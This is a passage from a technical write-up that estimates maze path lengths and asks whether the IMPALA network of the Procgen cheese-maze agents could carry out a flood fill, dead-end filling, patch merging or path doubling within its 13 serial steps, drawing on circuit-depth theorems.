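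| Side of maze | Least moves to top-right corner | Estimated average, exponent 1.09 | Estimated average, exponent 1.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 8.5 (exact) | 8.5 (exact) |
| 9 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| 13 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
| 17 | 32 | 38 | 46 |
| 21 | 40 | 49 | 61 |
| 25 | 48 | 60 | 76 |

Data from Mini and colleagues allow an indirect check. They sampled 10,000 mazes with the cheese in a random place, then discarded those with the cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 region and those without a decision square, which left 5,239 mazes. The decision square is where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the top-right corner.

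With 12 equally likely sizes and the cheese equally likely to be on any open square, the cheese should land in the top-right region in about 31 per cent of mazes, so about 6,900 should remain. About 1,700 of these (24 per cent) are missing and must have had no decision square. That happens when the cheese is on the path to the corner or, occasionally, beyond the corner, so the path took up very roughly 24 per cent of the open squares outside the region. If around ten squares of the path lie inside the region, this share falls between the 21 per cent or so implied by the lower estimates in the table and the 26 per cent or so implied by the higher ones. The test is not precise, but an average path of 200 moves, say, would be hard to reconcile with the result.

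Path lengths in individual full-size mazes will vary a good deal around the average, and more above it than below, because no path to the corner can be shorter than 48 moves. Paths are shorter when the cheese can be anywhere, as in the original game. The same scaling suggests that they average roughly 30 to 40 moves in a full-size maze. This estimate is looser, because detours are longer relative to the shortest possible path when the cheese is straight across or straight up from the mouse than when it is diagonal from it. In a 3 by 3 maze, for example, the room directly above the mouse is 2 moves away three times out of four and 6 moves away otherwise, so the average is 3 moves, 50% more than the minimum.

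### Dead ends and side branches

A path of 60 to 76 moves passes through 31 to 39 rooms. A full-size maze has 169 rooms, so about four fifths of them are in side branches off the path to the top-right corner. The deeper a branch is, the further a solver may have to look before ruling it out.

A dead end is a room with a single opening, and every side branch ends in at least one. The mouse's starting room and the top-right corner also count as dead ends if they have only one opening. A perfect maze has two dead ends, plus one for each room with three openings and two for each room with four. A 3 by 3 maze is a single corridor through four rooms, so two of them, or 50 per cent, are dead ends. A 5 by 5 maze has nine rooms, of which an average of 3.5, or 39 per cent, are dead ends when the 192 layouts are weighted by their probabilities.

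The share of rooms that are dead ends falls as mazes grow, because rooms in corners and along edges, which have fewer walls that could open, make up a smaller part of a larger maze. In a 5 by 5 maze, a corner room is a dead end 62 per cent of the time, but the centre room only 13 per cent. If all layouts are equally likely, the share approaches (8/π²)(1 − 2/π), or 29.5 per cent, in very large mazes. Kruskal's algorithm produces slightly more dead ends than equally likely layouts would, at least in 5 by 5 mazes, where the share is 39 per cent instead of 38. A full-size Procgen maze should therefore have a little over 50 dead ends.

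Most side branches are probably short, but a few contain a large part of the maze. One room is behind another if the mouse can reach it only by going through the other. The average number of rooms behind a room equals the average number of room-to-room steps from the mouse, because both averages count the same pairs of rooms, one on the way to the other. The average distance is 30 to 40 moves, or 15 to 20 room-to-room steps, so a room has 15 to 20 rooms behind it on average. Yet about three rooms in ten are dead ends with nothing behind them, and many others lead only to a room or two. A fairly small number of rooms must therefore have very large parts of the maze behind them. Some of these rooms are on the path to the cheese, but others are entrances to long side branches.

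The deepest side branch in a full-size maze seems likely to be 20 to 40 moves deep, though this is a guess from geometry and not a measurement. The top-left and bottom-right corners are each at least 24 moves from both ends of the path to the top-right corner. If the path stays near the diagonal, both corners lie at the end of side branches that cover much of that distance, usually with detours. If the path swings towards one corner, the other is still far away. The limit is much higher. A path along the left and top edges passes through 25 rooms and leaves a block of 12 by 12, and a single corridor through all 144 of these rooms would make a side branch 288 moves deep. Dead-end filling, which closes side branches from their tips inwards, would need 288 rounds to close this branch at one square per round.

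## Tracing a path one layer at a time

To find the path, the network needs a signal that spreads only through open squares. A flood fill is the simplest computation that does this. Researchers have built one by hand out of convolutions, so we can count how many layers the IMPALA network would need to run it.

### A flood fill made of convolutions

*Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata* (Earle, Togelius and colleagues, 2023) describes a network with hand-chosen weights. It repeatedly applies one convolution to a grid the size of the maze. One channel has a 1 at every wall, another has a 1 at the starting square, and the flood channel has a 1 at every square reached so far.

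At each step, every square gets a new flood value. The convolution adds up the old flood values of the square and its four neighbours. Its weights form a cross, with zeros in the corners because moves are never diagonal:

```
0  1  0
1  1  1
0  1  0
```

If the square is a wall, the convolution also subtracts 6. The five flood values and the starting marker can add up to at most 6, so a wall never ends up above 0. Earle and colleagues also trained some networks, and those without corner weights did about as well as those with them.

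The network then cuts the result back to the range from 0 to 1, so that a square with three reached neighbours counts the same as a square with one. Two ReLUs are enough for this, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is 0 when x is negative, x when x is between 0 and 1, and 1 when x is larger. The network can keep the two ReLUs in separate channels and leave the subtraction to the next convolution, so the cut needs no layer of its own. (Earle and colleagues also print a step function that equals 1 at x = 0, which would flood every open square at once. This looks like a slip, and the version with ReLUs avoids it.)

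Here is a small maze with one corner and one dead end:

```
#  #  #  E
A  B  C  D
```

The mouse is on B and the cheese is on E. The flood channel starts with a 1 on B and 0 everywhere else. The table shows the sums before the cut.

| Step | A | B | C | D | E | Wall above C | Reached afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −6 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −5 | A, B, C, D |
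| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −5 | all five |

In step 2, square C adds 1 to D and to the wall above it, but the wall's total is 1 − 6 = −5, which the ReLUs turn into 0. In step 3, the flood reaches the cheese, which is three moves from the mouse.

Ringel and de Bem (2018) proved in *Critical Percolation as a Framework to Analyze the Training of Deep Networks* that a rule like this makes no mistakes. Their network has to decide whether a path connects a starting point to the centre of a random maze. It uses the same cross of weights, but replaces the ReLUs with a sigmoid, a smooth switch between 0 and 1. A square's next flood value depends on whether the square is open and on the nine flood values in the 3 by 3 window around it, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The proof covers all of them and shows that each layer switches on exactly the squares that breadth-first search would. With d layers,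 the network therefore recognises a solvable maze only if its shortest path is at most d moves long. A corridor can wind through a large share of the squares, so to be right about every maze, a network would need a depth that grows with the number of squares, not just with the side of the maze.

### From a flood to a move

The agent needs to find the first move of the path to the cheese. When the flood reaches the cheese, it shows only that a path exists, which is always true in a perfect maze.

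The flood can carry this information if it has four channels, one for each direction. In step 1, each open square next to the mouse gets a 1 in the channel for its direction, so the square to the left gets a 1 in the "left" channel. Each channel then spreads by the usual rule, but treats the mouse's square as a wall. In a perfect maze, closing that square cuts the maze into separate parts, one behind each open neighbour, so no square can get a 1 in more than one channel.

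In the small maze, A gets the label "left" and C gets "right" in step 1. D gets "right" in step 2 and E in step 3. The cheese is on a square labelled "right", so the mouse should move right. The labels require three more channels than a single flood but no extra steps.

The network doesn't need an extra convolution to read out the answer either. In the last step, it can treat every square except the cheese as a wall. The only value above 0 is then at the cheese, in the channel for the correct move. The dense layer can sum each channel over all positions, and the network picks the action with the largest sum.

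A path of d moves therefore takes d serial steps if each step advances the flood by one square. A serial step is one convolution, which spreads the flood, followed by a nonlinearity, which keeps it out of the walls.

### Thirteen serial steps

The IMPALA network has 15 convolutions but only 13 serial steps, because no ReLU separates the last convolution of one block from the entry convolution of the next. The network definition in OpenAI's Baselines code (*models.py*) contains two such pairs, and each pair counts as one step. A ReLU follows the last convolution of block 3, just before the dense layer, so that convolution counts as a full step.

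The flood fill fails if there is no ReLU between two convolutions. The first convolution gives wall squares negative values, such as −5, and nothing sets them back to 0. The second adds these values to neighboring open squares, which can erase the flood there.

One ReLU can get around this by checking several conditions at once. Let F be the flood value two positions away, and let V and W be the wall values of the position in between and of the destination. ReLU(F − V − W) is above 0 only if the flood has reached the far position and the other two are open. A merged pair of convolutions covers a 5 by 5 window, so it could advance the flood by two positions if it had a separate channel for every two-step route (four straight ones and eight around a corner). This is no longer the plain flood fill, so the main count below assumes that each pair advances the flood by one position.

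### How far each step goes

A step moves the flood by at most one position, and the distance between positions depends on the stage of the network. With grid squares 2.56 pixels wide, the 13 steps come to this:

| Convolutions | Serial steps | Spacing, pixels | Grid squares per step | Grid squares in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1, entry | 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.4 |
| Block 1, first three residual | 3 | 2 | 0.78 | 2.3 |
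| Block 1, last residual, with block 2 entry | 1 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.8 |
| Block 2, first three residual | 3 | 4 | 1.56 | 4.7 |
| Block 2, last residual, with block 3 entry | 1 | 4 | 1.56 | 1.6 |
| Block 3, four residual | 4 | 8 | 3.13 | 12.5 |
| Total | 13 | | | 22.3 |

By this calculation, the flood can spread at most about 22 moves in one forward pass: about 3.5 in the layers where positions are closer together than maze squares, 6 in the layers with 16 by 16 feature maps, and 12.5 in the layers with 8 by 8 feature maps.

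The final receptive field is 141 pixels wide and extends 27 squares from its centre, five more than the flood's budget of moves. The three pooling layers account for 2.7 of those five squares. They carry information outwards, but they take the largest value in a window regardless of any walls in it. The two merged pairs account for the other 2.3. If each pair advanced the flood by two positions, the budget would be 24.6 moves.

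The count is too high at the beginning, because at least the first convolution has to tell the walls, the mouse and the cheese apart by their colours before the flood can start. This hardly matters, since that step adds only 0.4 squares. The last four steps add more than half of the total, so the total depends mostly on whether the flood really advances in those steps.

### Steps across a coarse map

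On 32×32 maps, every maze square contains at least one position, so the flood can run much as it does on the maze. On 16×16 maps, a wall one square thick can lie between two positions without touching either, and on 8×8 maps the positions are even farther apart. On these two smaller sizes, a flood that only checked whether each position was open would cross walls.

The coarse steps are therefore useful only if the channels at each position already describe the walls around it. Each position on the final map has to represent a patch of about 3 by 3 squares. Two corridors can pass through a patch without meeting, so a single mark for "reached" is not enough. The flood needs a mark for every place where a corridor can cross the edge of the patch, and a record of which crossings connect inside it. Patch merging would use the same kind of summary.

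We can roughly estimate how many channels this takes. Rooms are two squares apart, so a patch has about 1.6 possible crossings on each side, or about six in all. The flood spreads from one crossing to another if it has reached the first and the two connect inside the patch. Checking this takes one ReLU for each ordered pair of crossings, or 6 × 5 = 30 channels. Passing on the record of connections takes another 15 channels, one for each unordered pair, for a total of 45. With four direction labels, the checks take 120 channels instead of 30, and the total is 135.

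The maze agents have 128 channels at this stage and the standard version has 32. In this design, a labelled flood would need slightly more channels than the maze agents have, but the labels are unnecessary. If the flood starts from the cheese and the mouse's square is closed, the flood can reach only one of the squares next to the mouse, and moving to that square is correct. A flood without labels fits easily into the maze agents but not into the standard version. A cleverer encoding might need fewer channels, so this does not rule out the standard version.

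The network has enough room to store the maze's layout. A full-size maze has 2 × 13 × 12 = 312 walls that the generator could open, or about five for each of the network's 64 final positions. In the middle of the network, where Mini and colleagues looked for the cheese, the maze agents have 32,768 activations, or about 52 for every grid square.

Extracting the layout may be harder, because the positions do not line up with the squares. Neighbouring positions on the final map are 3.125 squares apart, so each of the eight positions along a side is offset differently from its nearest square, but the convolution applies the same weights at all of them. Mini and colleagues faced this mismatch when they edited single activations to redirect the mouse, and they mapped the 16 by 16 positions linearly onto the 25 by 25 squares to find which place in the maze an edit pointed to. An approximate location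 is good enough for attracting the mouse to part of the maze, but a flood that is off by one square can go through a wall.

The positions of the rooms also can't be built into the weights, because they vary with the size of the maze. The game centres each maze in the grid, so the rooms fall on every second square starting from the edge of the picture in a 25 by 25 maze, but are shifted by one square in a 23 by 23 maze.

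The network has enough time to work out the layout, because convolutions act on the whole picture at once and other channels can summarise every patch while the flood takes its first nine steps. Those steps reach almost 10 squares, several times the width of a patch. If training never produced such summaries, the flood would stop after 3.5 squares, and if it produced them only for the 16 by 16 maps, the flood would reach about 10.

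Even with perfect summaries, 3.1 moves per coarse step is only a typical value. The flood covers more moves per step when a corridor winds around inside one patch, because it gets through that stretch in a single step. It covers fewer when a corridor runs along the border between two patches and keeps crossing it, because every crossing takes a step.

### Floods from both ends

A flood can also start from the mouse and the cheese at the same time, so that each flood covers only half the path. Earle and colleagues' network does this with one flood channel for each end, and stops when the two floods overlap on a square. A separate channel records how long ago the flood reached each square. Another set of hand-chosen weights uses these ages to trace the path outwards from the meeting point in both directions. Tracing the path takes about as many steps as the flooding did.

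The IMPALA network could skip this tracing if the mouse's flood carries direction labels, because the flood's label at the meeting point is then the first move of the path.

The two floods together can cover a path of about 41 moves. This is not quite double what one flood can cover, because the last step has to compare the floods instead of advancing both. The first 12 steps advance each flood 19.1 squares, or 38.3 together. In the last step, the network can check whether the mouse's flood at one position and the cheese's flood at the next position are in connected corridors, which closes a gap of one more position, or 3.1 squares.

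The dense layer could make a cruder comparison, which would free the last convolution to advance both floods, for a total of 44.5. The dense layer has 256 units, which happens to be one for each combination of 64 positions and four labels. But a unit that only checked whether both floods had entered the same patch would sometimes be wrong, because the floods could be in corridors that don't connect within that patch.

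The number of channels is a tighter constraint than in the one-ended case, because the cheese's flood needs its own channels in addition to those for the mouse's labels. In the design above, the two floods together need more than the 128 channels the maze agents have, so the figure of 41 assumes an encoding that uses fewer channels.

### Diffusion from the cheese and the mouse

When TurnTrout asked for predictions, one reader suggested diffusion from the cheese and the mouse, which is a softer version of the two-ended flood. The reader also predicted "extraction of local connectivity information from fine-grained pixels into coarse-grained channels", which the coarse steps depend on.

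Diffusion spreads a value through open squares like a flood fill, but doesn't reset it to 1 at each step. Suppose only the cheese's square starts at 1, with the rest at 0, and at each step every square in a long corridor keeps a third of its value and passes a third to each neighbour. After ten steps, the value five squares away is 1,452/59,049, or 2.5 per cent. Ten squares away it is 1/59,049. In a maze the signal fades faster, because part of it spreads into side branches.

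The fading is useful because the value is higher closer to the cheese, so the mouse can pick a direction by comparing the squares next to it, without any labels. But a faint signal is easy to lose among the other numbers in a trained network, so the reader expected a threshold distance between the mouse and the cheese. Within that distance, the mouse would reach the cheese using something like diffusion, and beyond it the mouse would follow rules of thumb. The reader also thought that the network might confuse neighbouring paths with similar connections. Diffusion can make different first moves nearly indistinguishable in a way that an exact flood fill never does.

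Diffusion spreads one position per step, like the flood fill, so the flood budget is also the farthest distance it could cover. The fading makes its practical range shorter.

Some trained networks do behave like this. Earle and colleagues trained their repeated convolution on randomly generated 16 by 16 mazes with paths averaging about 9 squares, and the best versions reproduced the whole path in about 97 per cent, or slightly more, of new mazes of that size. Their method differed from the hand-built flood fill. Activity seemed to spread from both ends of the path and weaken along the way, after which the network strengthened the squares between the two ends and suppressed the rest. This is evidence that training can produce such a two-ended flood when the architecture repeats one step and the training target is the path itself, but the maze agents had neither advantage.

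The exact flood fill seems harder to learn. Ringel and de Bem trained networks of 16 layers on 16 by 16 mazes. When all the weights for spreading the flood started positive, three of seven runs learned a variant of breadth-first search that advanced in a checkerboard pattern. Its error was about 9 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. When the weights could be negative, none of 14 attempts got the error below 44 per cent. The output of those networks depended mostly on the number of walls near the maze's centre and not on the starting point. With 32 layers and 32 by 32 mazes, every run learned a similar shortcut. These results support Turner's weaker claim, that search is awkward for a convolutional network, even in an architecture made for it.

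### The budget against the paths

The table compares the two budgets with the shortest and longest possible paths from the mouse's starting corner to the top-right corner.

| Side of maze | Share of levels | Moves to top-right corner | One flood, 22 moves | Two floods, 41 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 17% | 4 to 16 | always fits | always fits |
| 7 | 8% | 12 to 28 | may fit | always fits |
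| 9 and 11 | 17% | 16 to 68 | may fit | may fit |
| 13 to 21 | 42% | 24 to 240 | cannot fit | may fit |
| 23 and 25 | 17% | 44 to 336 | cannot fit | cannot fit |

Based on estimated average lengths, one flood would cover a typical path in a 9 by 9 maze (18 to 20 moves) but not in an 11 by 11 maze (23 to 26). Two floods would cover a typical path in mazes up to about 15 by 15 (33 to 39 moves), and might or might not cover one in a 17 by 17 maze. In a full-size maze, the average path is an estimated 60 to 76 moves, far more than two floods would cover.

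Plain breadth-first search from one end therefore cannot explain how the agents reach the top-right corner in large mazes. At the start of the episode, it cannot find the path in mazes of 13 by 13 or larger, which make up 58 per cent of levels. For mazes of 15 by 15 and up, this holds however the steps are counted. Their paths take at least 28 moves, and a flood that advances one position per layer could not cover 28 moves even if all 18 convolutions and poolings respected the walls. For 13 by 13 mazes, the conclusion depends on the count, because the most direct path takes 24 moves and would fit if the merged pairs advanced the flood by two positions each.

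The case against two floods is weaker. Together, the floods would cover 46 moves if the merged pairs are counted twice, or 49 if the dense layer also compared the two floods. The most direct path through a full-size maze takes 48 moves, but typical paths in the largest mazes would still be too long.

If the cheese can be anywhere, as in the original game, some mazes of every size are within the network's reach, because the cheese may be next to the mouse. The average path in a full-size maze is then roughly 30 to 40 moves, which is too long for one flood but just about within range of two.

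The limits also apply to each forward pass separately, and the path gets shorter as the mouse advances. On a path of 60 moves, a one-ended flood could guide the mouse for the last 22. The network would need another way to choose the right branches during the first 38, where, according to the earlier estimates, some side branches are deep enough to add dozens of moves if the mouse enters them.

The numbers depend on the cross-shaped weights. The network can also use the corners of a 3 by 3 window, and with a separate channel for each kind of turn, a flood could go around a corner in one step instead of two. This would double the number of moves per step in a staircase-shaped corridor but make no difference in a straight one. Because of these faster turns and corridors that wind inside a patch, a flood with good local summaries could cover some paths that the table lists as too long. Unlike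 plain breadth-first search, it would handle several squares at once.

Other textbook searches would need more steps. Earle and colleagues also hand-coded depth-first search, which follows one corridor to its end before trying another. It adds only one square per step, so the number of steps grows with the number of squares visited, including those in dead ends.

A flood from one or two starting points leaves most of the network idle. While the flood is still near the mouse, the convolutions over the rest of the maze contribute only their summaries of the walls. Earle and colleagues point out that the second flood halved the number of steps using a few extra channels, and they suggest that still more channels could replace further steps with parallel work.

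## Faster ways to find the path, and what is proved about depth

A flood fill needs one step per move along the path because it extends the reached area only at its edge. Other methods work on all parts of the maze at once. For each method, the number of steps depends on either the depth of the side branches, the size of the maze or the logarithm of the path length. Some could therefore solve mazes whose paths are much too long for a flood fill.

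### Dead-end filling

Dead-end filling solves a perfect maze by closing every open square that is not on the path. In each round, every open square with only one open neighbour becomes wall, except the squares holding the mouse and the cheese. When no more squares close, only the path between the mouse and the cheese is left.

Take the 5 by 5 maze that Kruskal's algorithm produced earlier, with the mouse at G and the cheese at C:

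```
A . B # C
. # . # .
D # E . F
. # # # .
G # H . I
```

The path takes 12 moves, so a flood from one end needs 12 rounds. The only side branch leaves the path at F and ends at H. Round 1 closes H, round 2 closes the square between H and I, round 3 closes I, and round 4 closes the square between I and F, leaving only the path. Four rounds would also be enough if the path were three times as long.

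In a convolutional network, a round of filling takes one serial step, the same as a round of flooding. Open squares have the value 1 and walls have the value 0. The convolution multiplies a square's own value by 4, adds the values of its four neighbours and subtracts 5. An open square with two open neighbours gets 4 + 2 − 5 = 1, an open square with one gets 0, and a wall gets at most −1. Adding an extra 1 at the mouse and the cheese keeps those squares open, and the same pair of ReLUs as in the flood fill clips the result to the range from 0 to 1.

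The number of rounds equals the depth of the deepest side branch, perhaps 20 to 40 moves in a full-size maze, according to the earlier guess. On the coarse maps, filling needs the same kind of patch summaries as a flood and advances no faster, so it can also cover only about 22 moves.

But the mouse does not need the whole path. At a fork, only the wrong branches have to close, and side branches further along make no difference. The right branch never closes, because it contains the cheese. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replied to TurnTrout's request for predictions, was sure the network had learned to avoid shallow dead ends, but did not know whether it could identify deep ones. He suggested testing it on a maze with two long branches that both end in the top right, and moving the cheese from one to the other.

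For an agent without a memory, the way back to the starting corner is also a wrong branch. After 30 moves this branch is at least 30 moves deep, so filling takes at least 30 rounds to close it. In the example, a mouse at F would need ten rounds to rule out the way back, even though the cheese is only two moves away.

Filling therefore works best early in the episode and flooding late. On a path of 60 moves, filling could guide the mouse for the first 22 moves if the side branches there are no deeper than 22. A one-ended flood could guide it for the last 22, which leaves 16 moves in the middle. A flood from both ends, with its limit of about 41 moves, would cover this gap, but it would not cover the gap on a path of 76 moves. The agent might also need less than this, since a general tendency to move up and to the right would often be enough to choose between the way forward and the way back.

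Filling is slow on deep branches because it removes a corridor only from its tip. Some local rules from image processing avoid this. *Fast parallel shrinking to residues* (Hall, 1999) describes a rule that shrinks every connected shape in a picture to between one and three pixels. However much the shape winds, the rule needs at most half the sum of the picture's height and width in rounds, or 25 rounds for a 25 by 25 grid. A corridor through all 169 rooms is 337 squares long, so the rule must shrink it in the middle as well as at the ends. An older rule, from *On shrinking binary picture patterns*, uses a window of 2 by 2 pixels and also works on patterns of any complexity.

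To choose a move this way, the network could close the mouse's square, which splits the maze into one piece for each open neighbour. It would then shrink the pieces and check which neighbour's piece contains the cheese. This also assumes that marks for the cheese and the neighbours travel with the shrinking pieces. Twenty-five rounds are more than the network's 13 serial steps, but the number of rounds depends on the size of the maze and not on the length of its paths.

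### Merging patches

Nanda also guessed that the network might record which points on the edge of each small patch connect to each other, then join the patches into larger and larger ones. For the patch with the cheese, the network would also record which edge points lead to the cheese, and for the patch with the mouse, it would record the first move towards each edge point.

Suppose the network has summarised two parts of the example maze, one on each side of a vertical line between the second and third columns of rooms. The line has three possible crossings, and the top one, between B and C, is closed. On the left, the mouse can reach the middle crossing by first moving up, while the bottom crossing leads only to H. On the right, the middle and bottom crossings both lead to the cheese. Only the middle crossing connects to both the mouse and the cheese, so the mouse should move up. Comparing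 the two summaries takes the same number of steps however long the corridors are.

The summaries can be quite small. A line down a full-size maze has 13 possible crossings, one for each row of rooms. Corridors in a flat maze cannot pass over each other, which limits how the crossings can connect. If one corridor joins the first and third crossings and another joins the second and fourth, the two corridors must meet, so all four crossings are connected. Mix Barrington, Lu and colleagues (1997), in *Searching Constant Width Mazes Captures the AC0 Hierarchy*, prove that m points along a line can connect on one side in exactly as many ways as the m-th Catalan number:

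(2m)! / (m! × (m + 1)!)

For m = 13 this is 742,900, and a number of 20 bits is enough to identify one of these patterns.

Nanda first considered using a separate channel for each pair of edge crossings, but thought this might need too many channels. Thirteen crossings would need 13 × 12/2 = 78 channels, which fits within the maze agents' 128 but not the standard version's 32. An interior patch needs more because it has crossings on all four sides. If it is six rooms wide and six rooms high, it has 24 crossings and needs 276 channels.

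He then pointed out that it is enough to know which points belong to the same connected group. He thought the hard part was representing the groups without reassigning channels whenever two groups merge. The proof by Mix Barrington and colleagues contains a possible scheme, which labels each point with the lowest point number in its group. For example, 12332211 describes eight points in three groups, with point 1 connected to 7 and 8, point 2 to 5 and 6, and point 3 to 4. A network could have fixed channels for these labels, but after each merge it would still have to pass the new lowest number to every member of the group.

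The number of steps limits the network more than its memory does. A simple merge takes about two serial steps, one to check which crossings between the patches are connected on both sides and one to combine the results. After the third pooling, each position covers a patch about 3 squares wide. The width has to double three more times to reach 25, which takes six steps, but the network has only five left, including the dense layer. It could begin larger merges before the last pooling, or simplify the last merge, where only the groups containing the mouse and the cheese matter. Starting from a single square, five doublings would cover the whole maze and take ten of the network's 13 steps.

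This estimate assumes that the path crosses the border between two patches about once. The corridor that runs back and forth through every row of rooms crosses the middle line 13 times, which cuts it into 14 pieces. Joining 14 pieces in pairs takes four rounds, or eight serial steps for a single merge. Patch merging might therefore barely fit into a forward pass for mazes with fairly direct paths, but probably not for the most winding ones. The estimate also ignores the mismatch between positions and grid squares, which makes every summary harder to compute.

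Programs that can choose their own patches do better. *Pyramidal Connected Component Labeling by Irregular Graph Pyramid* (2021) gives a method that labels every connected region of a picture by merging groups of pixels in at most three levels. But the method's groups follow the shapes in the picture, while a pooling layer uses the same windows for every maze.

### Path doubling

Path doubling is the fastest of these methods. It starts with a list of all pairs of rooms one step apart. In each round, if the list contains a pair A and B and a pair B and C, it adds the pair A and C. If the list contains all pairs up to 4 steps apart, the next round extends it to all pairs up to 8 steps apart.

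In the example maze, the path from G to C has six room-to-room steps. Round 1 connects G to A, A to E and E to C, each through the room between them. Round 2 connects G to E through A, and round 3 connects G to C through E. In general, a path of L steps takes log₂ L rounds, rounded up. A typical path across a full-size maze has 30 to 38 room-to-room steps and takes five or six rounds. The longest possible path has 168 steps and takes eight rounds.

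Each round squares the reachability relation, a table of which rooms are connected. Let x(i, j) be 1 if the method has already connected rooms i and j, or if they are the same room, and 0 otherwise. *Near-optimal small-depth lower bounds for small distance connectivity* (Chen, Oliveira and colleagues, 2015) gives the next value as an OR, over all rooms k, of "x(i, k) and x(k, j)". A network can compute the ANDs in one serial step and the OR in the next, so five or six rounds take 10 to 12 steps, and the longest path would take 16. To find the mouse's move, the network would close the mouse's room and look up which neighbouring room is connected to the cheese.

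The IMPALA network could fit the twelve steps but not the table. The 169 rooms of a full-size maze form 169 × 168/2 = 14,196 pairs, while the final maps of the maze agents hold only 8,192 numbers. The ANDs are a bigger problem because each pair has 167 possible rooms in between, so every round has to check about 2.4 million combinations. No layer of the maze agents has more than 65,536 ReLU outputs. *Formulas vs. Circuits for Small Distance Connectivity* (2013) gives the same kind of count for general graphs, on the order of kn³ logic gates for n points and paths of length k.

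Path doubling also has to combine entries from anywhere in the table, because the room in between can be in any part of the maze, depending on the corridors. A convolution combines only neighbouring positions and uses the same weights everywhere, so it cannot look up an arbitrary entry. Patch merging is in effect a version of path doubling that works within this limit, because it only joins connections at a shared border.

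A wider network could use fewer rounds, but one standard construction needs a vast number of extra units to save a few. Chen and colleagues describe this construction, which checks all possible paths up to some length t in one round, treats the connected pairs as single links, and repeats. With t = 6, two rounds cover 36 steps. The first round needs relatively few units in a maze, because each room has at most 4 × 3⁵ = 972 six-step routes that never turn back. The second needs far more, because as many as 84 rooms can lie within six steps of a given room, and choosing five intermediate stops gives up to 84⁵, or about 4 billion, combinations for each starting room.

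### What is proved about depth

A wide enough network needs only one hidden layer. A full-size maze has 312 walls that the generator could open, and 168 of them are open. Suppose the network's input has a 1 for each open wall and a 0 for each closed one. One unit can then detect one particular maze by adding the 168 values that should be 1, subtracting the 144 that should be 0, and subtracting 167. After a ReLU, the result is 1 for this maze and 0 for every other. With one such unit for every combination of maze, mouse position and cheese position, the network can store the correct move for each.

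There are roughly 10⁷⁵ full-size mazes, so nobody could build this network. But the construction shows that a limit on depth alone never rules out a function on a finite set of pictures. Turner's claim that search is "basically ruled out" therefore needs a limit on width as well, or must be about a particular algorithm.

Computer scientists usually study this trade-off with circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate can have any number of inputs. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest route from input to output, and its size is its total number of gates. As Chen and colleagues recount, Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size cannot decide connectivity, which is whether a path joins two given points. This means that for any fixed depth and any polynomial p, circuits with at most p(n) gates fail once the number of points,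 n, is large enough.

This result does not apply directly to neural networks, because a ReLU unit can add up its inputs and so compute functions that a single AND or OR gate cannot. It is also about graphs in which any two points may be linked, and mazes are a special case where rooms link only to their neighbours.

Mix Barrington and colleagues prove that searching a long maze with a fixed width of k rooms is complete for a class called Π_k. This class contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with k alternating levels of AND and OR gates, ending in an AND. "Complete" means that the maze problem belongs to the class and that every other problem in the class translates into it. Since k − 1 levels are not enough for some problems in the class, they are not enough for all mazes of width k either. The required depth depends on the maze's width but does not grow with its length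 or the length of its paths.

The proof uses walls instead of corridors. Two rooms on the edge of the maze are connected unless a continuous wall runs from edge to edge between them. The circuit checks every pair of places on the edge where such a wall could start and end to see whether a wall joins them. This is again a maze problem, with walls in the role of corridors, and the new maze is one row narrower. Repeating the swap reduces the width to 1, where two rooms are connected if every link between them is open.

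A full-size Procgen maze has a width of 13 in this sense, because Mix Barrington and colleagues give their walls no thickness. Thirteen levels of gates are therefore enough. Each level needs roughly one gate for each pair of rooms on the edge. An edge of 48 rooms has 1,128 pairs, the next level has 946, and so on, for a total of about 5,000 gates. Each gate needs only one ReLU unit, because the AND of m inputs is ReLU(sum − m + 1) and the OR is 1 − ReLU(1 − sum).

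By this count, a fully connected network with 13 layers and fewer than 1,500 units per layer could compute whether the bottom-left and top-right corners of any 13 by 13 grid of rooms are connected, even if the path is 336 moves long. If the starting corner has two openings, the network can find the correct first move by computing whether the corners are still connected when one opening is closed.

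The IMPALA network also has 13 serial steps, but this is a coincidence. It could not run this circuit, because many of the gates have hundreds of inputs from all around the edge of the maze, while a convolution reads only a small neighbourhood. Still, the circuit shows that 13 steps are not always too few, so Turner's stronger claim has to take into account what each layer can connect as well as the number of layers.

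Less is known about mazes whose width also grows. Mix Barrington and colleagues cite a result by Blum and Kozen that a program can search any maze in logarithmic space, meaning that its working memory grows only as the logarithm of the maze's size. Reingold, in *Undirected Connectivity in Log-Space*, proves the same for every graph whose links work in both directions. This is easy to see in a perfect maze, because a mouse that keeps its right-hand side to the wall eventually visits every room and only has to remember where it is and which way it is facing. But such a program can take a great many steps one after another, and the IMPALA network can perform only a few sequential steps in one forward pass.

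*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) constructs a transformer that decides whether two points are connected in any graph with n points. Transformers are the networks behind large language models, and their attention mechanism lets each position read from any other, which path doubling requires. This construction has 18 layers for preparation and reading out the answer, plus two layers that carry out path doubling, one for the ANDs and one for the ORs. The transformer repeats these two layers log₂ n times, rounded up. The input must also include n³ empty positions as working space.

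A full-size maze has 169 rooms, so this comes to 34 layers (18 + 2 × 8) and about 4.8 million empty positions. If some widely believed but unproved conjectures about complexity are true, a transformer whose depth stays fixed as the graph grows cannot solve the problem, even if its width grows polynomially.

### Growing mazes and a maze of fixed size

None of these theorems settles whether the IMPALA network can solve a maze of 25 by 25 squares. Most of them are about mazes that grow without limit, so even if circuits of a fixed depth and polynomial size must eventually fail, the first failure could come at 25 squares a side or at 25 million.

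In one of the sharper results of this type, Chen and colleagues prove that any circuit of depth d that detects paths of length up to k among n points must have at least n^(c × k^(1/d)/d) gates, where c is some positive constant. This bound holds for k up to n^(1/5), which is about 2.8 when n = 169, so for that n it covers only paths of one or two steps. A second version covers all path lengths but grows more slowly. Neither version gives the value of c, so neither can be used to calculate the minimum number of gates for a particular maze.

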